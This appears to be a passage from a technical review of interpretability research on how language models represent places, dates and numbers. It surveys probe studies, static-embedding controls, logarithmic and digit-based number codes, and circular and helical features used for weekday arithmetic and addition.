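A static word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that occur near it in a large body of text. It has no layers and does not process names in context. Gurnee and Tegmark contrasted an "enormous collection of superficial statistics" with representations that reflect the real world. Barenholtz used static embeddings to test how much superficial statistics could achieve, with the same names, the same training and test split, and the same kind of probe.

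The simplest version represents a name by the average of its words' vectors. With three standard sets of vectors (GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText), R² was between 0.50 and 0.59 for the coordinates of world places and between 0.42 and 0.57 for year of death. The names of places further east tend to have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "centred" and "organising", while the names of western places are closer to words connected with American universities and cities. A probe can combine thousands of these small associations to estimate longitude.

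Averaging word vectors gives the same result for every place called London, so Barenholtz also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. The table compares the methods on the names that have such a vector.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
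| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on year of death in R². But Pythia's typical distance error on places is half that of the article vectors. R² can be the same despite this difference because it depends on squared errors, so a few places predicted on the wrong continent can outweigh many good predictions.

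The article vectors also have an advantage in this comparison, because someone has already matched each name to the right article, whereas a language model must work out from the name alone which place or person it refers to. Barenholtz therefore treats the result as an existence proof that, once the place or person is known, fixed word associations are enough to produce most of the probe's performance.

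Probes on Llama-2-7B improve on those on GloVe mainly by placing names in the right country or century. On the wider set of names covered by GloVe, R² is higher for Llama-2-7B by 0.41 for latitude, 0.35 for longitude and 0.28 for year of death. Within countries, however, the correlation between predicted and true latitude is only 0.35 for Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.06 for GloVe. Within centuries, the correlation for year of death is 0.12, so the probe hardly orders people who died in the same century. Replacing each of Llama-2-7B's predictions with the average prediction for its true country removes all detail within countries, yet raises R² from 0.88 to about 0.93.

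Most of this gain comes from processing in the model's layers. The vector that Llama-2-7B looks up for the last token, before any layer has run, does about as well as static embeddings on coordinates and worse on year of death. Averaging the looked-up vectors of all the tokens in a name brings year of death to about the level of static embeddings too. However, richer word associations would also carry information about country and century, since places in one country share a language, institutions and neighbours. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the layers refine those associations or build a different kind of representation.

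The largest transformer that Barenholtz tested has 7 billion parameters, so the control has not been applied to the 70-billion-parameter model behind the best-known results. A static embedding also produces no text, so although it can serve as a baseline for what a probe reads, it can't show what happens when a researcher changes an activation inside a working model.

### More parameters, and an objection to the maps

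The size trend also holds for models much smaller than Llama-2. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, fitted the same kind of probe to many model families, including GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and BERT. Even very small models yielded a recognisable map, and R² rose steadily with size in every family. BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, did as well as a Pythia model three times larger, so size was not the only influence.

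Larger models also have longer activations, which give a probe more weights to fit. Godey and colleagues checked for this by joining each activation to a copy of itself, which did not improve the scores. This is a weak check because a copy contains no new directions. Barenholtz ran a stronger one by cutting Llama-2-7B's activations from 4,096 dimensions to 300, the length of a static vector, and R² fell by only about 0.02.

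Larger models had lower average error on every continent, but their errors differed more between countries in relative terms, as measured by the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. Errors were larger in the Southern Hemisphere and smaller for countries whose names occur often in the training text. A place's population made no difference. We would expect this pattern if the map depends on how much text about each country a model was trained on.

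Some newer models still have poor knowledge of detail within cities. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, gave three open models coordinates in Los Angeles and London and asked them to describe each spot. Before extra training, two models did worse than descriptions picked at random from other spots, and the third did only slightly better. The task goes from coordinates to words and tests the model's output, so it does not repeat the New York City probe, but both results suggest that knowledge of streets and neighbourhoods is limited.

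Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, object to the conclusions drawn from the maps. In one experiment, they took the coordinates of places in ten leading football countries from Gurnee and Tegmark's data, added noise, mixed in many random numbers, and passed everything through a small untrained network. A linear probe on the network's activations produced a rough but recognisable map. They argue that because a network with random weights understands nothing about geography, a map recovered by a probe is no evidence of understanding.

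The experiment is less damaging than it looks because the network received the coordinates as input. Llama-2 receives only a name, and something has to connect that name with a location. A comparison with static embeddings avoids this objection because they start from the same names.

In their second experiment, they fitted probes for inflation to a language model that other researchers had trained to classify US central bank statements. They then gave the model invented sentences about rising or falling bird numbers, worded like statements on monetary policy. The probes predicted higher inflation when bird numbers rose and lower inflation when they fell, though the effect was smaller than for sentences about prices. The probes had learned to respond to wording that usually accompanies inflation. Probes for places could likewise depend on words that usually accompany a region.

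### Does the model use the coordinates?

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons aligned with the probe directions to find out whether Llama-2 uses the information the probes extract. A neuron is one unit in a layer's feed-forward network, which reads from the residual stream along one direction and writes to it along another. They found several neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe and whose activations track latitude, longitude or date. These neurons formed during training on text, without any coordinates as targets, so they cannot be artifacts of the probes.

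The activation of one neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Gurnee and Tegmark gave the model a title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", and set the neuron's activation to a range of values. Changing this activation alone changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, a film and a book.

They also set individual neurons to zero and looked for the Wikipedia passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, the ten worst-affected passages were all about climate, and in seven the model had to predict a code such as "Aw" for a tropical savanna. For another, the word to predict was often "Europe". These effects are consistent with neurons that track latitude or longitude, but also with neurons that only mark tropical climates or European places. For the two time neurons, the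 worst cases were mostly titles of songs and albums, which have less to do with dates. The intervention on decades is therefore the study's clearest evidence that the model uses one of these features, and it covers only three prompts.

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, intervened on whole directions in Llama-2-13B. They asked the model for people's birth years and predicted its answers from its activations using partial least squares, a method related to PCA that finds the directions most closely related to a target. Seven directions gave an R² of 0.91. Across the properties and models they studied, including latitude and longitude, two to six directions were enough to reach 95% of the best score.

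They then pushed activations along one direction at a time. For the philosopher Karl Popper, who was born in 1902, the model's answer moved to 1929, 1932 and then 1941 as the push along the first direction grew. Pushing the opposite way moved it to 1887, 1882, 1619 and then 1888. Five of the six leading directions shifted the answer in a mostly consistent order. The model's answer depends on these directions, but birth year isn't confined to a single line. A long push along any one direction can have erratic results, possibly because it moves activations outside the region where those for real people lie.

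For places, the interventions are less conclusive. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) studied the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. They changed its activations for city names to make the coordinates predicted by a probe more or less accurate, then asked the model which country each city was in. Making the coordinates more accurate increased the share of correct answers by only 0.2 percentage points, while making them less accurate reduced it to close to zero. Since a large enough change to an activation can ruin any prediction, the drop alone doesn't show that the model was using location.

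A more specific test changed Tokyo's coordinates to those of Buenos Aires. A classifier applied to the model's last layer then gave higher scores to Argentina and Brazil and lower scores to Japan, China and South Korea, as one would expect if later layers use location. However, the shift was too small to change the predicted country.

### Flat map, loop or globe

The maps in Gurnee and Tegmark's study are flat because the probes predict latitude and longitude, which are the axes of a flat map. On such a map, 179° east and 179° west are at opposite edges, though they are two degrees apart on the Earth. If a model stored longitude as a circle, nearby places on either side of the 180° meridian would stay close together.

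A linear probe can reach a high R² even if the model represents longitude as a circle. The limit is 0.61 for a complete circle, as in the earlier table, but few places lie in the Pacific between 150° east and 125° west. If values are spread evenly over the rest of the circle, the best linear probe reaches 0.90, the same as Llama-2-7B's score for longitude in the table above.

Barenholtz's test with missing continents is also ambiguous on this point. With the Americas left out, the median error in longitude for Llama-2-7B was 152.5°. A linear probe would produce nearly the same error even if the model represented longitude as a perfect circle. If the probe were fitted to points spread evenly around that circle from 20° west to 180° east, it would place a city at 90° west at about 67° east, an error of 157°. A probe that had learned nothing and output a typical longitude from the other continents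 would also be wrong by a similar amount.

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, tested whether longitude forms a loop in text-embedding-004, a Google model that turns a text into a single vector. They took the difference between the vectors of a few example places at opposite ends of a range and ranked other places along that axis. They did this for well-known cities in three stretches going east. The correlation between the ranking and the true order was 0.79 from Manhattan to Budapest, 0.70 from Budapest to Tokyo, and 0.93 from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan.

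The Pacific result is evidence against the model representing longitude as a single straight line from −180° to 180°. On such a line, an axis from Tokyo to Manhattan would place San Francisco beyond Manhattan instead of before it. But three good rankings do not show that the stretches of longitude join into a ring. Each city's name also came with its country, so an axis that only separated American names from Asian and Australian ones could produce much of the Pacific order. Feuerstein and colleagues conclude only that the model may represent longitude as a circle, and they have not yet tried a circular projection.

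A full globe would need three dimensions, with each place at a point (x, y, z) on a sphere. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove that word statistics can make coordinates linearly decodable. They describe models' geographic maps as curved sheets, but a curved sheet need not close into a sphere. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for a sphere using the night sky. They gave seven open models prompts asking what lies near each of 188 stars, constellations and other objects, then fitted linear probes to the three coordinates of a sphere instead of the two of a flat chart. In six of the models, the probes could locate objects left out of the fitting, with best R² values of 0.65 to 0.85 and lowest median errors of 12° to 21°.

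They then compared the sphere with a flat chart of the sky. Some coordinates of the two are so closely correlated that either shape could explain them, so they also tested the remaining coordinates separately. The sphere's remaining coordinates still helped explain the distances between activations, but the chart's longitude, which jumps at the edge of the chart, did not. The Llama-2 maps lack this comparison. The sky result also depended on the prompt: with general questions about the same objects, the sphere almost disappeared from the leading components. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes worked on bare place names, so a search for a globe in Llama-2 would have to vary the prompt as well as the target coordinates.

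## The size of numbers: an even scale or a compressed one

A model can use the size of a number without doing exact arithmetic, for example to tell that a town of 900 people is much smaller than one of 90,000. The simplest way to represent size would be a line in activation space, with the vectors for larger numbers further along it. These vectors could be evenly spaced or get closer together as the numbers grow. Researchers have reported evidence for both, and also evidence that models store digits separately.

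### Two ways to space a number line

Equal distances represent equal differences on a linear scale and equal ratios on a logarithmic scale. The table gives the position of four numbers on each scale, with 1 at position 0 and 1,000 at position 100.

| Number | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position on a linear scale | 0 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 100 |
| Position on a logarithmic scale | 0 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 |

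Noise large enough to make 990 and 1,000 hard to tell apart on a linear scale would do the same to 1 and 10. On a logarithmic scale, 10 is as far from 20 as 500 is from 1,000.

Weber's law, a nineteenth-century finding about human perception, holds that the smallest difference a person can notice is a fixed fraction of the starting value. With a Weber fraction of 0.2, someone who can just tell 10 from 12 can also just tell 100 from 120 and 1,000 from 1,200. A logarithmic scale with the same amount of noise everywhere produces this pattern, because the distance between the two numbers is the same for all three pairs on that scale.

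### Reading values and measuring distances

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave Llama-2 and Mistral-7B addition questions containing numbers of 2 to 10 digits. They fitted linear probes to the activation at each number's last digit. R² was high at every layer, and nonlinear probes did no better.

Every probe predicted log₂ x instead of x, because the values covered too wide a range for a stable regression. The result is therefore not evidence for an even scale, despite the paper's title. "Linear" here means that a weighted sum of the activation's entries estimates the logarithm of the number. The estimates are also imprecise, coming within 1% of the true value less than half the time at every layer. Over this range, even an R² of 0.999 would leave a typical error of about 20% in the number itself.

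AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, measured how models space numbers. They took groups of numbers around successive powers of ten, such as 981 to 1,020, and projected their activations onto the first principal component. They estimated β, the ratio of each gap between neighbouring groups to the previous gap. An even scale gives a β of 10, because the distance between successive powers of ten grows tenfold at each step. A logarithmic scale gives 1, and stronger compression gives less than 1. They repeated the analysis with partial least squares (PLS), the method that Heinzerling and Inui used for birth years.

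| Model | β, PCA | β, PLS | Rank correlation with size, PCA | Same for letter strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.33 | 1.93 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 | 0.41 | 0.56 |

With PCA, every model's β is far closer to 1 than to 10. With PLS, β is higher in every model, though the estimate for Mistral-7B is very uncertain. AlQuabeh and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that PLS is fitted using the true values, which distorts the spacing to match them. The two methods also use different layers in most models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first component barely orders the numbers, so its β means little.

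The last column comes from a control that used random letter strings of the same lengths as the numerals. Each group of numbers has about one digit more than the group before, so a model that stored only the length of a numeral would also have a β of 1. In Llama-2-7B and GPT-2 Large, the letter strings are poorly ordered, which is evidence against length as the explanation. In Pythia-2.8B, they are almost as well ordered as the numbers and their β is nearly the same (0.53), so length may account for much of the compression in that model.

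### Can both results hold?

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, tried to settle the disagreement by comparing distances between whole activations. The main test used 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, each placed in five sentences. Cacioli averaged each number's activations, measured the distance between all 325 pairs of averages, and tested which scale predicted those distances best. At the best layers of Llama-3-8B, differences in log magnitude predicted the distances with an R² of 0.83 to 0.88, compared with 0.14 to 0.32 for differences in the numbers themselves. The logarithmic scale fit better than the linear one at all 16 later layers of both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

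Digit count could have produced part of this fit, so Cacioli separated its effect from that of log magnitude. Log magnitude explained 55% to 63% of the variance in distances after controlling for digit count, while digit count explained 8% to 15% after controlling for log magnitude.

Cacioli argues that the linear and logarithmic findings are compatible because a smooth logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches, so a linear probe can recover values from it. This argument fails over the range that Zhu and colleagues used. If activations stored only log x along a line, a linear probe for x would reach an R² of about 0.76 on the numbers 1 to 1,000, but only about 0.30 on numbers sampled the way Zhu and colleagues sampled theirs.

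Cacioli says that Zhu and colleagues found a linear target worked better than a logarithmic one, but Zhu and colleagues report using log₂ x throughout. Their probes would succeed on a logarithmic number line, so the two results don't conflict. The probes can't establish the spacing, however, because a probe can read a quantity from directions that hold little of the variance, as on the wide helix. The evidence for compression therefore comes from the distances. Cacioli acknowledges that other smooth compressions would fit them about as well as the logarithm.

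Compression would suit the training data. Cacioli found that in 500,000 web documents, the frequency of a whole number n falls roughly as n to the power −0.77, so small numbers are the most common. A logarithmic scale gives those numbers the most room. Cacioli did not train models on other distributions, so the link between number frequency and compression remains a correlation.

### Digits on separate circles

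Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, propose that models store each digit on its own circle with a period of ten. The number 375 would then be stored as three angles, one each for 3, 7 and 5. Numbers that are close together in this representation are not always close on a magnitude scale.

| Pair | Difference | Distance in log₁₀ | Digits that differ |
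|---|---|---|---|
| 199 and 200 | 1 | 0.002 | 3 |
| 200 and 300 | 100 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 200 and 900 | 700 | 0.65 | 1 |

Llama 3 8B's errors reflect the digits of numbers more than their magnitude. When it added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, whereas noise on a magnitude scale would mostly produce near misses. Llama 3 has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, so these errors don't come from writing the answer one digit at a time. Levy and Geva also asked the model which of two numbers was larger when they differed in only one digit. It was wrong on 6% of pairs that differed in the units, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds, although a magnitude scale should have made the hundreds by far the easiest.

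Levy and Geva then fitted probes that map an activation to a point on each digit's circle. For numbers up to 2,000, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral-7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. A probe that placed all 2,000 values on one circle was right less than 1% of the time, but it needed far more precision, since each value had only 0.18 degrees of the circle, compared with 36 for each value of a digit. Comparing bases is fairer because digits in base 9 or 11 require about the same precision as digits in base 10. Accuracy in other bases was typically no higher than 20%.

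These results rule out a precise value encoded on a single circle, but there could still be a rough magnitude scale alongside the digits. Levy and Geva accept that several representations may coexist. We can't tell from Cacioli's 26 numbers how much each representation contributes, because all but two (15 and 150) have a single nonzero digit. The digit-count control tests only how long a numeral is, not which digits it contains.

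A follow-up study, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026), measured distances among numbers in two narrower ranges, 4 to 20 and 70 to 130, in six models. Log distance plus a fixed jump between numbers with different digit counts fit the measurements better than log distance alone at every later layer tested. A jump at 15 or 150, where the digit count doesn't change, made little difference. The boundary at 10 matters even in Llama 3, where 9 and 10 are both single tokens, so the number of tokens can't be the only cause.

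For numbers around 100, the best rank correlation between log distance alone and the measured distances was only 0.14 to 0.44 across the five instruction-tuned models. Adding the jump raised this to between 0.32 and 0.68. Log magnitude therefore describes the arrangement of 5, 50 and 500 much better than that of 85, 95 and 105. The helical number codes found when models do addition also combine a term for size with circles for digits.

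### What changes when researchers edit a number

To test whether Llama 3 8B uses the digit circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and reversed one digit's position on its circle at layer 3, which should change the digit by 5 (for example, turning 375 into 325). The model gave exactly the expected number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. An intervention along a linear magnitude direction produced the target number less than 1% of the time. However, Levy and Geva amplified the reversed component 19-fold in the digit edits, because they assumed it had to outweigh other copies of the number.

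Zhu and colleagues found further evidence for digit-by-digit representation in Mistral-7B, which has one token per digit. At each digit, a probe can read the running value, meaning the number so far, such as 56 at the second digit of 5678. For the question 5678 + 1234, they replaced the activation at the second digit of 5678 with the one from the same position in 9999. The answer rose by 300, as if 5678 had become 5978, so the model used the digit and not the running value that the probe could read there. If it had used the running value, the number would have become 9978.

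The magnitude direction has some influence on the answer. When Zhu and colleagues pushed activations along it in layers 14 to 19, the model answered with a larger number 73% of the time. They counted any larger number as a success, including 12515 in place of 6455, so the test concerns only rough size.

Cacioli tested comparisons such as "three dozen" against "twenty-eight". In Llama-3-8B, pushing activations along a magnitude direction at layer 5 changed the answer probabilities by less than 3 percentage points, which was about four times the effect of random directions. At layer 23, where the logarithmic geometry was strongest, the ratio was only 1.2. The direction came from a probe with 4,096 weights fitted to 26 numbers, so other directions would have fitted equally well and might have had different effects.

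The models' answers don't reliably follow Weber's law either. Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose with the ratio between the two numbers. Its Weber fraction was 0.20, within the usual human range, but the confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral-7B's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference. Both models performed at chance when comparing durations or distances, although their activations for these quantities also had logarithmic spacing. Those questions mixed units, as in "1 year" and "200 days", so the models may have failed to convert the units rather than to compare the quantities.

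### Mixed notation and ordinary text

A magnitude code would be most useful if it applied to every notation. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) tested whether it does, using pairs such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. They trained linear probes to predict log₂ of each number from the activations of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For Mistral-7B, a probe trained on both notations had an R² above 0.998 and a median error of about 2.3%.

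A probe trained on only one notation did not transfer well to the other. R² fell to 0.56 when a probe trained on ordinary decimals was tested on scientific notation, and to 0.34 in the reverse case. A direction that works for both notations exists, but training on only one does not select for it.

Accuracy was also much lower on real text. For numbers in arXiv papers, R² was 0.51 and the median error was 19%. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers with different roles in a text may occupy different subspaces, which a single linear probe can't combine.

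Results from web text also suggest that the orderly number lines in other studies may depend partly on their uniform prompts. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, fitted probes for a number's order of magnitude in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. The best R² on held-out numbers was between 0.54 and 0.69. It took four or five principal components to capture 90% of the variance in the average activations for the nine orders of magnitude, and these averages showed no clear progression from small to large. For the column of a table, one component captured more than 90%. None of the 20 sparse-autoencoder latents that varied most with order of magnitude rose or fell steadily with it.

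Yuchi and colleagues also compared the accuracy of probes with that of the models' own answers. A linear classifier applied to activations at the end of the question identified the larger number 94% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. When the same seven models answered the question after seeing one example, they were right only 50% to 70% of the time. The larger GPT-4.1, whose activations are not public, was right 94% of the time.

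The classifier learned from 8,000 labelled pairs, whereas the models saw a single example, so the gap does not mean that the models had a finished answer and failed to express it. Llama-2-7B chose whichever number was in the same position as the correct answer in that example, and switched position when Yuchi and colleagues swapped the example's two numbers. After fine-tuning on the task, the seven models averaged 92%. Adding the classifier's error to the training objective raised the average to 95%, with gains in six of the seven models. This suggests that a clearer internal comparison helps the models answer, but Yuchi and colleagues did not test this by editing the representation while a model was answering.

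### How context moves the number line

If the number line changes position with context, a probe fitted in one setting can fail in another even though the line is still there. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) examined this for the numbers 1 to 9 in BERT, GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models. The researchers wrote sentences for different tasks, including counting objects, comparing numbers, doing arithmetic and naming the next number, and recorded the activation at the number in each sentence.

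Researchers tested whether two tasks use the same part of activation space by measuring how much of one task's variance was captured by the other task's main principal components. In the mathematical version of Qwen2.5, the share was mostly below 0.2. It was higher for closely related tasks, such as naming the next number and naming the previous one, where it was 0.36 to 0.42.

The context moves the number line into a different subspace but mostly keeps the numbers in the same arrangement. After shifting, rotating and rescaling the points for one task to match those for another, Hu and colleagues found an average mismatch of about 0.01. When they shuffled the numbers' labels, the mismatch was between 0.08 and 0.27. Linear combinations of the components for two tasks typically had correlations of 0.8 to 0.9.

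In the same Qwen model, the direction that distinguishes odd from even numbers was at 89 degrees to the direction for size, so a later layer could read either one with almost no interference from the other. The direction for prime numbers was at 69 degrees to the size direction, which fits the fact that primes become rarer as numbers grow.

### Years measured from the present

The numeral 1874 can be a quantity or a year, and the two uses call for different scales. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524, then repeated the task with the same numerals described as numbers. They tested whether the ratings fit a logarithmic scale centred on a reference year R. For two years i and j on the same side of R, the distance is

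| log |R − i| − log |R − j| |

and for years on opposite sides the two logarithms add. With R set to 2025, the distance between 2005 and 2015 is 0.30 in base-10 logarithms, while that between 1805 and 1815 is only 0.02. The table compares this scale with an ordinary logarithmic scale and with edit distance, the number of characters one must change to turn one numeral into the other. Each figure is the R² of a regression on the models' ratings.

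| Model | Years: ordinary log | Years: log distance from 2025 | Years: edit distance | Numbers: ordinary log | Numbers: log distance from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.41 |

In Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-14B, the best-fitting scale changed when the word "year" was added, as expected if these models treat years differently from quantities. But the reference-year scale fitted the year ratings best in only six of the 12 models, and in GPT-4o it also fitted plain numbers slightly better than the ordinary logarithm did. In several models, edit distance predicted the year ratings nearly as well, which also suggests that the models mix digits with magnitude.

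Li and colleagues fixed the reference year at 2025 instead of estimating it from the regression. In a separate check, the point where models rated neighbouring years as least alike fell between 2010 and 2024 in the five models with a fairly clear result.

The models' activations show a similar pattern. In the Qwen models, probes could read the ordinary logarithmic distance between two years in early layers. They read the distance based on 2025 most accurately in later layers. Li and colleagues also identified neurons that are more active when a numeral follows "Year" than when the same numeral follows "Number". In the larger models, these neurons were least active for years near the present. In one layer of Qwen2.5-72B, the logarithm of the distance from 2025 explained 76% of the variance in their average activity for past years. None of these tests involved changing activations, so they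 don't establish that the neurons cause the ratings.

The models also rated pairs of future years as more alike than pairs of past years. Three separate text-embedding models likewise placed future years close together. Li and colleagues suggest this is because few documented events distinguish one future year from another in the training text.

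## Numbers, weekdays and months: circles and helices in addition

If the seven weekdays lie evenly around a circle, "three days after Friday" means three steps on from Friday, and the step from Sunday to Monday is like any other. In 2024 Engels and colleagues found circles for weekdays and months inside language models, and showed that moving a model's activation around the circle changes its answers. But a 2026 study of a Llama model suggests that the model doesn't add by moving around these circles.

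### When a feature needs two dimensions

A circle takes up two dimensions, but so does any pair of unrelated numbers. To tell the two cases apart, Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into two parts, a and b, that meet either of two conditions. The first is that the parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), as in their example of the latitude and longitude of places. The second is that the feature is a mixture, in which the inputs fall into two separate groups and b is zero throughout one of them. An example is a set of dog breeds with one direction each. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible.

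Real activations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the researchers measure how close they come. They search for the rotation that makes the two parts least informative about each other, and for the straight band that contains the most points. Weekdays on a circle do well on both measures because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, however the axes are rotated, and no straight line passes through more than two of the seven days.

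To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and ran PCA on the result. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2 small, those for weekdays, twentieth-century years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on the two measures combined. The circle usually appears in the second and third principal components. The first principal component reflects how strongly the feature is present, which sets the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone. In Mistral 7B, "weekend" falls between Saturday and Sunday on the circle of weekdays, and "winter" between December and January on the circle of months. The researchers looked through about 2,000 groups from that model and found no clear cases besides weekdays and months.

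### Moving a weekday around its circle

The definition is statistical, so a feature can satisfy it and still have no effect on the output. To test for an effect, Engels and colleagues wrote 49 prompts like "Two days from Monday is" and 144 like "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125 of them correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has circles for both weekdays and months, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as by guessing.

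*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* trains a linear probe in Mistral and Llama to predict a day's point on a circle from the first five principal components of the activation at that day's name. For a prompt about Monday, it then writes in the point for another day, such as Thursday, and sets the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. If the model uses the circle, its answer to "Two days from Monday is" should change from Wednesday to Saturday.

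In the early layers, this shifted the two answers' scores almost as far as replacing the whole activation with one from a real Thursday prompt. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the day to the final token. Intervening on the circle usually worked better than swapping the first five principal components, but the comparison favours the circle, because the swap left any other copies of the day in place.

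The plane that the SAE found in layer 8 of Mistral worked nearly as well as the probe's and transferred better to other layers. When both planes were applied to layer 6 without refitting, only the SAE's still changed the answers.

They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the pattern of answers suggested that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" mapped to points between Monday and Tuesday, so positions between the days are also meaningful.

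These results establish that later layers read the day from this plane, but not how the model adds two days to the day. The interventions would have the same effects if later layers identified each day by its sector of the circle and looked up a number for it.

Engels and colleagues found one hint about how Mistral does the addition. In layer 25, at the final token, the leading components showed no circle for the answer. But when they subtracted everything that the starting day and the number of days could each predict alone, a clear circle ordered by the answer remained. They suggested that the model may add angles, as tiny transformers trained only on modular addition do.

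### Adding 27 and 15 with angles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argued in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that language models add ordinary numbers in this way. They studied three models on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% of the sums correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

GPT-J's activations for single numbers had one component that rose almost in a straight line from 0 to 99, along with periodic patterns that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100, partly because our number system is base 10. They then fitted the activation for a number a as a weighted sum of nine functions:

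a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

This is an ordinary helix when there is a single period, but with four periods the curve winds at four speeds at once as it climbs. Its intrinsic dimension is still 1. Its embedding dimension for whole numbers is 8 rather than 9, because the sine with period 2 is zero at every whole number.

The proposed method of addition is called the Clock algorithm because it works like hands turning on a dial. On each circle, it adds the two numbers' angles and counts a full turn as zero.

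| Part of the helix | 27 | 15 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 180° | 180° | 360° = 0° | The answer is even |
| Period 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | It leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| Period 10 | 252° | 180° | 432° = 72° | Its last digit is 2 |
| Period 100 | 97.2° | 54° | 151.2° | Its last two digits are 42 |
| Line | 27 | 15 | 42 | Its size is about 42 |

No step carries a 1 from the units to the tens. The period-100 circle could in principle give the answer alone, but 42 and 43 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. The circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 help to separate neighbours like these, which are 180 degrees apart on the period-2 circle, but they can't separate 42 from 52, which share a point on all three. GPT-J's mistakes fit this pattern. When it gave a wrong number, the number was 10 too low 46% of the time and 10 too high 28% of the time.

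Adding angles takes more than adding vectors. On the period-10 circle, for example,

cos 72° = cos 252° × cos 180° − sin 252° × sin 180°

and a weighted sum of activations can't multiply two of its own inputs. The feed-forward networks, which are nonlinear, would have to do that part. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected that GPT-J uses identities like this one but could not isolate the calculation.

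### Where the helix works and where PCA beats it

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the activation at that number with the fitted point for the right one. They measured how much this raised the right answer's logit, which is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. The table compares four substitutes for the original activation: the helix, the circles without the line, the first nine principal components, and a polynomial. Each figure is the substitute's largest average rise at any layer, as a percentage of the largest rise from restoring the whole activation. A figure above 100 means that the substitute's largest rise was greater than the original activation's.

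| Task | Helix | Circles | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86 | 82 | 74 | 37 |
| a − 23 | 95 | 88 | 83 | 39 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83 | 78 | 96 | 83 |
| a × 1.5 | 66 | 62 | 85 | 62 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 113 | 114 | 102 | 90 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68 | 65 | 71 | 44 |

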